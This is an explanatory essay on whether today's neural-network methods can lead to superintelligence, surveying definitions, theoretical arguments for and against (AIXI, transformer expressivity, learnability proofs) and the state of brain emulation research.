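# Can today's AI methods lead to superintelligence? The evidence from brains and from brain-like machines

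## What is being asked: superintelligence, current methods and biological intelligence

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical form of AI that would be far more capable than people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, programs in which many simple connected units learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The units are named after the brain's neurons and loosely modeled on them. Some researchers expect these systems, or later ones built along similar lines, to far surpass human ability. Others think they lack something essential that brains have. Part of the disagreement arises because the two sides often mean different things by "superintelligence", by "current methods" and by the comparison with brains.

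### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, uses almost the same standard, median human performance on most cognitive tasks. It adds that the first AGI will be superhuman at many things, because today's models already are.

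Other authors set different thresholds. Forecasters often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Hendrycks and colleagues used a well-educated adult as their standard in 2025, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a stricter definition. In heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he reserves the term AGI for a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have, "And I mean all." A system could do most office jobs as well as the people who now hold them and still not meet his definition because it lacked one of those abilities.

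Definitions of superintelligence differ even more. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all areas, among them social skills, wisdom and creative work in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community, although they can do things that no single person can. In his view, they are not intellects, and they perform worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

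Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which an ASI must outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform that group in a tenth of the time or less. If there were 20,000 experts, it would have to improve on 200,000 person-years of skilled work within a year. The 2010 cutoff keeps the standard fixed, since experts with later technology might build an ASI and use it to solve the problem.

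A system that surpassed every living mathematician, physician and diplomat at their own work would meet Bostrom's definition. To meet Genewein and colleagues' definition, it would also have to surpass whole research fields and large corporations. Genewein and colleagues also allow millions of copies of one model, working in parallel, to count as a single ASI. Bostrom allows "an ensemble of networked computers" but excludes organisations, so it is unclear whether he would count a million cooperating copies of a human-level system. His conversation test would not exclude them, since one copy could speak for the rest. A forum post, *For the Record* (2023), sets a higher bar than either definition, counting only feats that would leave no room for argument, such as launching intergalactic colony ships.

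All of these definitions require breadth, so AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, is not a superintelligence under any of them. The thresholds do not need to be sharp. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, an idea they take from the Legg–Hutter measure, which averages a system's performance over every computable task.

### How developers make a current system

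A neural network is a long calculation that turns numbers representing words, image patches or sounds into other numbers by passing them through many layers of units. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by connection strengths called weights, adds them up, applies a simple function and sends the result onward. The weights hold what the network has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an image network whose first layers may come to detect edges, which deeper layers combine into faces. Most leading systems use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism calculates which parts of the input matter most for interpreting each other part.

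Training starts from random weights, which produce gibberish. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training program then looks up what actually came next and computes a prediction error, usually

error = −ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct continuation. If *p* was 0.25, the error is about 1.39. If it was 0.5, the error is about 0.69, and a network that was certain and right has an error of zero.

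The program then adjusts the weights by gradient descent. For each weight it calculates the slope of the error, meaning how fast the error would rise if that weight went up slightly, and moves the weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope.

With a slope of 0.2 and a step size of 0.01, the weight drops by 0.002. An algorithm called backpropagation finds the slopes for all the weights in one backward sweep through the layers. The AI industry now depends on backpropagation, although in 1998 Bostrom thought that it worked fine for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well.

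Developers repeat this cycle over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network learns a good deal of grammar, chemistry and law without anyone programming them in, because learning them lowers its error.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may reflect what human raters prefer or come from automatic checks, such as whether code runs or a sum is right. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the stages after general pretraining, which use synthetic reinforcement-learning tasks and carefully chosen data, have started to match and overtake pretraining in the computation they use. Scaling current methods therefore now includes expanding these later stages as well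 as training bigger networks on more text.

Developers also let the finished model use extra computation on each question by writing out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A system without this step answered "sugar cube", while a reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean.

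The system's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. It can consult the conversation so far, search the web or reread notes it saved earlier, but none of this changes the network. The weights change when the developer trains it further. The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* describes Hassabis's view that humans learn at every moment, while models learn only every few months.

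### Three readings of the question

"Can today's methods lead to superintelligence?" has at least three readings, and a person can consistently answer each one differently.

1. Does the present recipe suffice if developers only scale it, with larger networks, more data, more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer?
2. Does a descendant of the present recipe suffice, one that keeps large trained neural networks but adds or replaces parts such as the memory, the learning rule or the architecture?
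3. Can present systems help researchers find a successor that suffices, even if the successor works on quite different principles?

Yann LeCun and Hassabis disagree less than they seem to, because they are answering different questions. LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning (the training of many-layered networks), says that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (November 2026). He is answering a narrow version of reading 1, since developers already train on images and sound as well as text. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning, but without a language model at its core. Hassabis expects AGI in five to ten years and told the newsletter Big Technology that known techniques still have "plenty of headroom". He also said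 that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs", and named continual learning and better memory as candidates. That is a yes to reading 2, and it leaves reading 1 open. The two may still disagree about how much of today's language model AGI will keep.

The same ambiguity affects reports of what the field believes. Genewein and colleagues write of a "relatively broad consensus" that the present recipe will not reach even AGI. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, guesses that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to ASI. Both are impressions rather than poll results, and they conflict less than they appear to. Byrnes notes that many of these people, when asked directly, readily grant that important changes to the algorithms may come first, so their view matches reading 2, a smooth path with changes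 along the way.

Sources differ on how much a method can change and still count as a descendant of today's methods. Genewein and colleagues call continual learning, longer working memory and training for robust decisions "evolutions" of the current paradigm, and reserve "paradigm shift" for changes such as completely new architectures or optimisation procedures. *For the Record* offers a rule of thumb: a design still belongs to deep learning if it has millions of randomly initialised parameters in largely uniform layers and a simple algorithm updates them. Astral Codex Ten focuses on how recent a common ancestor AGI will share with today's chatbots, given that neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010 and the transformer from 2017. AGI would fall close to reading 1 if the two lines split after 2017, but would barely fit even reading 2 if they split in the 1950s.

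Reading 3 needs its own threshold, because almost any tool helps a little. It becomes interesting if present systems can do so much of the research that the successor arrives far sooner than people alone would have managed. Byrnes answers no to reading 1, saying that extra kinds of data, more reinforcement learning and better supporting software will not do it, "not soon, not ever". He grants that language models will probably be useful in the search for their replacement, but only as the programming library PyTorch is useful, which falls below the threshold for reading 3. *For the Record* predicts that the first ASI will contain no deep learning, yet explicitly allows that deep-learning systems may have helped design its hardware. One commenter replied that the key question was whether AI built by machine learning could itself build a superintelligent successor. Someone could accept the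 whole prediction and still answer yes to that question.

### Features of biological intelligence

People who say that AI systems share "aspects of biological intelligence" usually have some of the following in mind.

- Distributed networks: plainly present, since both brains and AI models spread their work over very many simple units.
- Learning from experience: plainly present in training, where the experience consists largely of recorded data.
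- Learning from reward: plainly present, in the form of reinforcement learning.
- Generalisation to new problems: disputed in extent. François Chollet argued in 2019 that enough training data can buy skill without any general reasoning ability; AI systems have since turned out new mathematical manuscripts by the hundred.
- Lasting memory: disputed. Models can save and search notes, but *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists long-term memory storage among their weak points.
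- Learning from little data: disputed, partly because the result depends on the unit. A child hears far fewer words than a language model reads, but LeCun reckons that a four-year-old has taken in about as much raw data through the eyes.
- A body: mostly absent. AI models steer some robots, though in early 2026 they could not yet do useful housework. The dispute is over whether intelligence needs a body at all.

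Even the brain features that current AI clearly has are only rough likenesses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) grades brain models by their biological detail, and ordinary artificial networks fall at or near the bottom of several of its scales. These networks typically have one type of neuron where a brain has many, and little or no representation of time. Whether these differences matter for intelligence is an open question. According to the report, nobody yet knows which biological details even a faithful copy of a brain would need.

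### Copying a brain and extending AI methods

Brains also enter the argument as something to copy. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. They illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

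Brain-like AGI lies between emulation and ordinary AI research. Such a system would use the brain's learning principles without copying any individual. Byrnes, its best-known analyst in AI safety, explains in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that he means copying or reinventing the brain's high-level algorithms without low-level details such as spiking neurons. Bostrom's 1998 list of requirements fits this route well: fast enough hardware, the right learning rules, an adequate initial architecture and a rich stream of sensory input.

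| Route | What builders copy | What they must know first | What they train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | One particular brain: its neurons, connections and dynamics | A full wiring map, cell and synapse properties, and recordings of activity | Very little; they fit the model to recordings, and the original brain has already done the learning |
| Brain-like AGI | The brain's learning algorithms and overall architecture | How the brain learns, and what structure it starts with | A new system, which learns from its own experience |
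| Descendant of current methods | No brain; at most a few loose ideas from neuroscience | Which parts today's systems lack, and how to add them | A large neural network, on data and reward |

Evidence for one route does not necessarily support another. The human brain proves that a physical learning system can reach human-level intelligence, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to rediscover its algorithms. It gives much weaker support to the claim that next-word prediction and reinforcement learning will reach that level. Similarly, a language model passing every exam would be little evidence about whether neuroscientists could emulate a mouse brain. The routes do partly overlap. A descendant of today's AI that used the brain's learning rule could also count as brain-like AGI. AI software already helps map brains by tracing neurons through microscope images, so an emulation could in principle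 be the successor described in reading 3.

Even a faithful emulation of an ordinary person would be only an AGI. Its operators would have to run it faster, copy it or improve it to reach superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's technology allows, would amount to superintelligence. The case is weaker under Bostrom's definition, because a very fast copy of an average mind may still have less scientific creativity than the best human minds.

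## Theoretical arguments for and against

Some arguments about superintelligence start from a fact that nearly everyone accepts, such as the existence of human brains. Others start from theorems about what computers can calculate or learn. Most of these arguments concern machines in general, so applying them to today's methods requires extra assumptions.

### The existence argument

The simplest argument that machines can have general intelligence runs as follows:

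1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. The human brain produces general intelligence.
3. A computer can do whatever a physical system like the brain does.
4. Therefore a computer can produce general intelligence.

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a more careful version of the argument. His premise is that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws. He argues that people will eventually be able to emulate it, since they keep learning more about biological machines and no limit to that progress is in sight. An emulation would behave roughly as a person does, so it would be a human-level AI. He concludes that such an AI will exist within centuries unless a "defeater" prevents it, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build it.

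Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. A critic can answer that evolution may have needed enormous luck. Evolution's success on Earth is weak evidence against this, because people could only find themselves on a planet where it had succeeded.

Several philosophers reject the inference from intelligent brains to intelligent computers. Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build an artificial system that uses the same processes, since his own argument does not require an ordinary computer. This reply applies to artificial intelligence in general but not to today's AI, which runs on ordinary computers. John Searle objects that an emulation might behave intelligently without understanding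 anything. Chalmers sets this aside because he measures intelligence purely by behaviour, which is also what matters for the definitions of superintelligence used here. He takes more seriously the possibility that something nonphysical influences the brain. He sees little evidence for it but does not consider the question settled.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) contains a theorem that an AI system which is both accurate and trusted, as the paper defines those terms, cannot be a human-level reasoner, also by the paper's definition, at program verification, planning or working out which points in a network connect. The theorem rules out only having all three properties together. A system that sometimes made mistakes, as people do, could still reason at human level.

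Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the most recent attack on the existence argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They are strict materialists and accept that the brain is physical, but they argue that nobody can obtain a good enough model of it. To simulate a brain from the laws of physics, a programmer would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, the equations governing them, and a description of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. A computer powerful enough to run the simulation would be useless without those inputs.

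Landgrebe and Smith also make an argument about learning from the past. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player who keeps playing loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. Human life, they argue, is non-ergodic in a much messier way, so the situations an AI meets in use will always differ from those in its training data, and good results on past data don't guarantee good results in the future.

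A machine that learns from the past has no guarantee of coping with situations unlike any it has met. Neither do people, yet they cope well enough to count as generally intelligent. Evolution also produced brains without a particle-by-particle model of one. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is therefore a serious objection to copying a particular brain from physics alone, but a much weaker objection to building a different system that learns.

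### The gap between a possible machine and a training method

Even if every premise of the existence argument holds, it shows only that some machine would be generally intelligent. Chalmers acknowledges that his arguments do not show how people will first build one. He lists brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning as candidates, and doubts only direct programming. In 2010 he thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

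Defenders of neural networks sometimes try to close the gap with the universal approximation theorem, which Cybenko and, separately, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved. Take any continuous function *f* from inputs to outputs, with the inputs confined to a closed and bounded region, and any error tolerance ε, however small. Then there is a network with a single hidden layer that computes a function *g* such that

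|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| < ε for every input *x*, where *g*(*x*) = *C* · σ(*A* · *x* + *b*).

Here *A* contains the weights into the hidden units, *b* contains their offsets, σ is the function each unit applies (any continuous function except a polynomial works), and *C* contains the weights out of the hidden units. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can produce it.

As Landgrebe and Smith point out, the theorem does not guarantee that training on finite data will find the right weights. It also sets no limit on how many hidden units the network might need. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) makes the point about training with a theorem that Blum and Rivest proved in 1992. They considered a network with two hidden units and one output unit, and asked whether any choice of weights would make it classify a given list of examples correctly. Even this question is NP-complete,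 so nobody knows a method that answers it quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

That result concerns the worst case, including lists of examples designed to be difficult. Developers routinely train networks with billions of weights on real data, and they do not need a perfect fit. So the theory does not settle the question. Gradient descent may fail to find suitable weights even if they exist, or it may work well on the problems people care about even though it would fail on contrived ones.

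### The cortex as evidence for a different algorithm

Byrnes uses the existence of the brain to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is a roughly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and accounts for most of what is special about human intelligence. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, so he infers that the algorithm is fairly simple. It is also extremely general, since the same brain design, without modification, let humans invent farming, science and rockets, none of which had any obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

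Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. If one of them were correct and complete, a programmer could turn it into software that sees, talks, founds companies and invents scientific theories. No such software exists, so Byrnes concludes that researchers have not yet discovered the cortex's learning algorithm. He expects it to be far more powerful than language models and to need far less computation.

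Some readers of the post objected that researchers have already built alternatives to the transformer, such as RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, which match it without clearly beating it. If different designs perform alike, the design may matter less than the amount of data and computation, and a much better algorithm may not exist. Another reader replied that the alternatives may share a weakness because they all belong to the same general approach. The evidence fits both explanations, since developers train all these designs in similar ways on similar text.

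Another objection is that the cortex may do the same kind of thing as a transformer, which is to build a large predictive model of the world. Language models would then be missing some equivalent of the older structures beneath the cortex, and AGI might be a language model with extra parts. Such a system would be developed from current methods. Neuroscientists do not agree on how the cortex works, but that does not count against this possibility, because they might not recognise a familiar algorithm in such a different form.

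The argument from the genome is also weaker than it looks. A compact description does not distinguish the brain from today's AI, because the transformer and its training procedure also fit on a few pages. Billions of people, not a single brain, invented rockets over thousands of years by storing what they learned in books and institutions, and it is unclear how much of the achievement to credit to the brain's learning algorithm.

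Byrnes also considers the objection that if a much better method existed, someone would have found it by now. He concedes that sudden, belated breakthroughs are rare in technologies with great profit potential, but offers wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin as examples. His case that another route to AGI exists is fairly strong, since people learn in a way that nobody has reproduced. That case gives much less support to his further claim that language models will never reach AGI, which he presents in the post as a belief he will not defend.

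### Why human level need not be a ceiling

If some machine does reach human level, there are good reasons to expect that machines will go further. A person cannot double the size of their brain or copy their memories into someone else. Genewein and colleagues list the ways in which digital systems escape such limits:

- They can take in and produce information very quickly. Today's language models can already read several books in seconds.
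- More computing power lets them think faster, or explore more possibilities in parallel.
- Their working memory can be far larger than a person's, and they can memorise large parts of the internet.
- They can move to a better computer, perhaps even while running.
- Operators can copy them exactly, including everything they remember, and can pause, back up and restart them.
- They can share experience in full instead of describing it in words.

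The last advantage is that copies of a network can share what they learn, because learning consists of changes to their weights. Suppose a thousand identical copies each spend a day on a different job. The training software can average the weight changes from all their work and apply the result to every copy, so that each benefits from a thousand days of experience. Such sharing has limits, however. Genewein and colleagues note that watching a recording of someone else's decisions is not always enough to learn to make one's own, since the recording may not show what caused what.

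They also mention some advantages of brains. Analog computation could in principle use less energy. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can communicate so little per second, and that a machine without this limit may never need to form them. Even a superintelligence would have to wait for the results of experiments it could not simulate, and it could not send signals faster than light.

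Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, since developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer, but better brain emulation may only produce more faithful copies of brains. He then suggests that a system smarter than its designers could design a still smarter one, and so on up to superintelligence.

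That chain depends on each gain in intelligence bringing a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system. Chalmers gives an example of how this could fail. An improvement of 10% might lead to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, so that even an endless series would raise intelligence by only about 21%. Nobody knows which pattern real systems would follow. But even if each redesign brought a smaller gain than the last, a developer could still run the systems faster and make more copies of them.

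### A mathematical ideal of intelligence

Another approach is to define perfect intelligence mathematically and then ask whether current methods approximate it. The Legg–Hutter measure scores an agent by how much reward it collects across all possible tasks:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every μ in *E*.

- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the intelligence score of the agent π.
- The agent π is any rule for choosing the next action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
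- An environment μ is a world that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate.
- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The factor 2^(−*K*(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 5-bit program has a weight of 1/32. If these were the only two, a specialist that scored 1 in the complex environment and 0 in the simple one would get 0.031 overall. A generalist that scored 0.6 in both would get 0.094, so the measure rewards breadth.

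AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score, by definition. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, starts with the weights above, and updates them as evidence arrives:

new weight of μ ∝ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × the probability that μ gave to what the agent has observed.

Suppose that one hypothesis takes 10 bits to write down and another takes 12. AIXI initially treats the simpler one as four times as probable. If the simpler hypothesis gives each observation a probability of one half and the longer one predicts every observation with certainty, then after three observations the longer one is twice as probable. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the hypotheses. It explores without any special instruction, because learning which world it is in usually leads to more reward later.

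No computer can run AIXI. There are infinitely many hypotheses, and finding *K*(μ) would require knowing which shorter programs eventually produce μ and which run forever, which no general procedure can determine. Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computation, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for each modest gain. A conceptual problem is that AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable. A critic may also doubt that average performance over all computable worlds is much evidence of usefulness in this one.

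Genewein and colleagues nevertheless see data compression as a link between AIXI and pretraining. If a model gives the correct next word a probability *p*, a compression program can use the model to store that word in about −log₂ *p* bits. The word takes 2 bits if *p* is 0.25 and 1 bit if *p* is 0.5. The training error −ln *p* is the same quantity in different units, so a network that predicts text better also compresses it better. AIXI predicts by Solomonoff induction, which is the ideal version of this because it considers every possible program that could have produced the data. Pretraining uses one large network instead of that infinite collection of programs, and gradient descent instead of exhaustive search. Developers could then add planning to the predictor, as AIXI does, through reinforcement learning and extra computation when the model answers.

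On this view, current methods are a limited approximation to perfect intelligence that improves with scale, and Genewein and colleagues see no fundamental theoretical barrier to their reaching superintelligence. They call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive", even though the group includes Legg and Hutter themselves. The reasoning assumes that the network can express the necessary computations and that training can find them. There is also no estimate of how much data or computing power would be enough, and an approximation that improves with scale might still improve too slowly to matter.

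### What a transformer can compute

Theorists have studied the first of those assumptions in detail. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes the whole input in parallel, which makes the network fast, but the fixed number of layers limits how many operations it can perform one after another. In a shell game with five cups, for example, each swap changes the positions left by the one before. A person can follow the game by updating their memory after every swap. A transformer that has to answer immediately must work out the final position with the same few dozen layers whether there were ten swaps or ten thousand.

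Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that earlier work had shown that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using simple logic gates and majority-vote gates. Most theorists believe that it excludes many step-by-step tasks. The limit holds whatever the network's weights, so more training would not remove it.

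It changes when the model can write intermediate steps before it answers. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much the transformer gains as the number of steps grows with the length of the input, *n*:

| Intermediate steps | For an input of 1,000 words | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | About 10 | Slightly more at best; probably still not whether a route connects two points in a one-way network |
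| Proportional to *n* | About 1,000 | Any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the shell game |
| Polynomial in *n*, for example *n*² | About 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Their proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each word the transformer produces records one step of the machine. To take the next step, the transformer uses attention to find what the machine last wrote at its current position on the tape. The text serves as the transformer's memory, which makes up for the network's lack of internal loops.

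The negative results depend on widely held but unproved conjectures, for example that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes containing these tasks. The positive results depend on an idealised transformer, with simplified attention and slight changes to the standard design. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, add that the theory allows inputs of any length, while a real model has a fixed maximum, such as 256,000 tokens (words or word fragments). A million steps per question could also require an impractical amount of computation. Still, the limits on a single pass are no longer a good argument against current methods, because leading systems write out intermediate steps. These results don't show whether training will find weights that use those steps well.

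### Whether human-level AI is too hard to learn

The most ambitious impossibility claim concerns learning itself. It comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The engineer has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed size, whose behaviour is slightly more human-like than chance:

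Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *s* is a situation that takes up to *n* bits to describe, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains those that a person might show in that situation. If 4 out of 16 behaviours would be human-like, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and the program has to do better than that by a margin ε(*n*). The margin can be small and shrink as situations become more complex, though no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Dr. Ingenia only needs to succeed with a probability that meets a similarly low standard.

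Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no practical method can do this. Their proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives inputs labelled 0 or 1 and is guaranteed that either a small, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. In 2022 Hirahara proved that telling these cases apart is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow far faster than the size of the problem. That result relies on the standard conjecture that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

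Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give it the labelled examples, treating the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours. They could run it several times, test each program on fresh examples and keep the best. A perfect predictor would exist if that program beat a coin toss, and not otherwise. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so the fast learning method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that differs from people in an enormous number of situations.

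Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a flaw in this reasoning. In the informal description, the examples come from human behaviour, but in the proof they can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. The theorem therefore shows that no method can learn from every such source, which computer scientists already knew, but leaves open whether a method could learn from people. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that no computer can learn to tell bright images from dark ones, or to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, although neural networks have classified those photographs since 2012.

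The difference is that real data has structure. Photographs contain edges and objects, and human chess moves follow the rules of chess. A learning method can exploit these regularities through its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. A convolutional network, for instance, looks for the same features in every part of an image, which suits photographs. To repair the proof, someone would have to show that human behaviour lacks any structure that a practical method could exploit. Guerzhoy considers one repair, based on people's ability to carry out arbitrary algorithms, including ones whose results look random to an observer. He replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that the task may become much easier to learn if the training data includes their written steps.

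Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is also about imitating people, which a superintelligence would not have to do. It could surpass people at science or engineering while behaving quite unlike them, much as AlphaGo plays moves that no human would choose. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machine learning will succeed. Perhaps no one will ever find an inductive bias that suits the whole range of human thought. A mathematical proof either way is unlikely soon, because it would need a precise description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

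## Attempts to copy brains in computers

The builders of a brain emulation would copy a brain that has already done its learning, so they would not need to find the right learning method. In principle, they could succeed without understanding why the brain is intelligent. They would need data, however, and nobody has yet collected enough to emulate even a worm with about 300 neurons.

### What an emulation requires

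The work has six steps.

1. Record the living brain. Researchers usually give the neurons a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell, and film them through a microscope. Electrodes are faster but reach far fewer cells. This step has to come first if both kinds of data are to come from the same animal, because the next one destroys the brain.
2. Map the wiring. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.
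3. Infer how each neuron and synapse (a connection between two neurons) behaves. Modellers adjust the unknown values until the model's activity matches the recordings. The most informative recordings come from experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off with light, a technique called optogenetics, because they show what causes what.
4. Run the model. A computer updates every neuron's voltage in tiny steps of time and passes signals along the connections.
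5. Connect the model to a real or virtual body. Events in the world must excite the right sensory neurons, the motor neurons must move the body, and the movement must change what the model senses next.
6. Test the model against the animal, using behaviour and brain activity that played no part in the fitting.

The online edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets minimum criteria for calling a model a brain emulation. The model must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses and represent different types of cell. Its neurons must be at least "point neurons", which have a voltage but no shape, and it must resolve time finely enough to show individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. "Nearly all" means 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, although another edition puts the threshold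 at 90% of neurons. A model that meets these criteria may still be a poor copy, since accuracy is a separate question. The criteria also leave out plasticity, the way connections change with experience, so a model could qualify without being able to learn.

The distinction between simulation and emulation comes from a roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008. They listed eleven possible levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum effects, but didn't decide which was necessary. The experts they consulted leaned towards the middle of the list, between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside each cell. The 2025 minimum is therefore at the less detailed end of the range those experts favoured. By 2025, every tool on the roadmap had improved, but researchers still hadn't established which level is the right one.

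### Where each animal stands

Most of the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues and describe the field in 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Single neurons recorded at once | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | All, in about ten datasets | About 50% | A virtual worm that crawls towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain photographed; corrections under way | About 80%, roughly once a second | Separate circuits, such as one that holds the eyes steady |
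| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All, for a female brain and for a male brain with its nerve cord | Part of the brain; images of the whole are too coarse | The whole brain, with very simple neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% | Up to a million, about 1% | Patches of cortex with partly guessed wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% | Tiny samples from patients | Human-sized test runs without a human wiring map |

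The worm is the most discouraging case, because biologists published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons, and there is still no emulation of it. One reason is that many of its signals do not travel along the mapped connections, as experimenters found when they activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the response across 23,433 pairs. The worm also has over 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act at a distance, and no simulation includes them. Individual worms also differ in as much as 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections. The virtual worm in the table, BAAIWorm, contains 136 detailed neurons and 96 muscles, but its makers had to set the strengths of its synapses by searching for values that reproduced recorded activity.

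Other researchers have trained ordinary neural networks to predict what a worm's neurons will do next, without modeling its biology. With recordings from 284 worms, the predictions stayed accurate for about 20 time steps of 0.7 seconds each. Doubling the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. At that rate, predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

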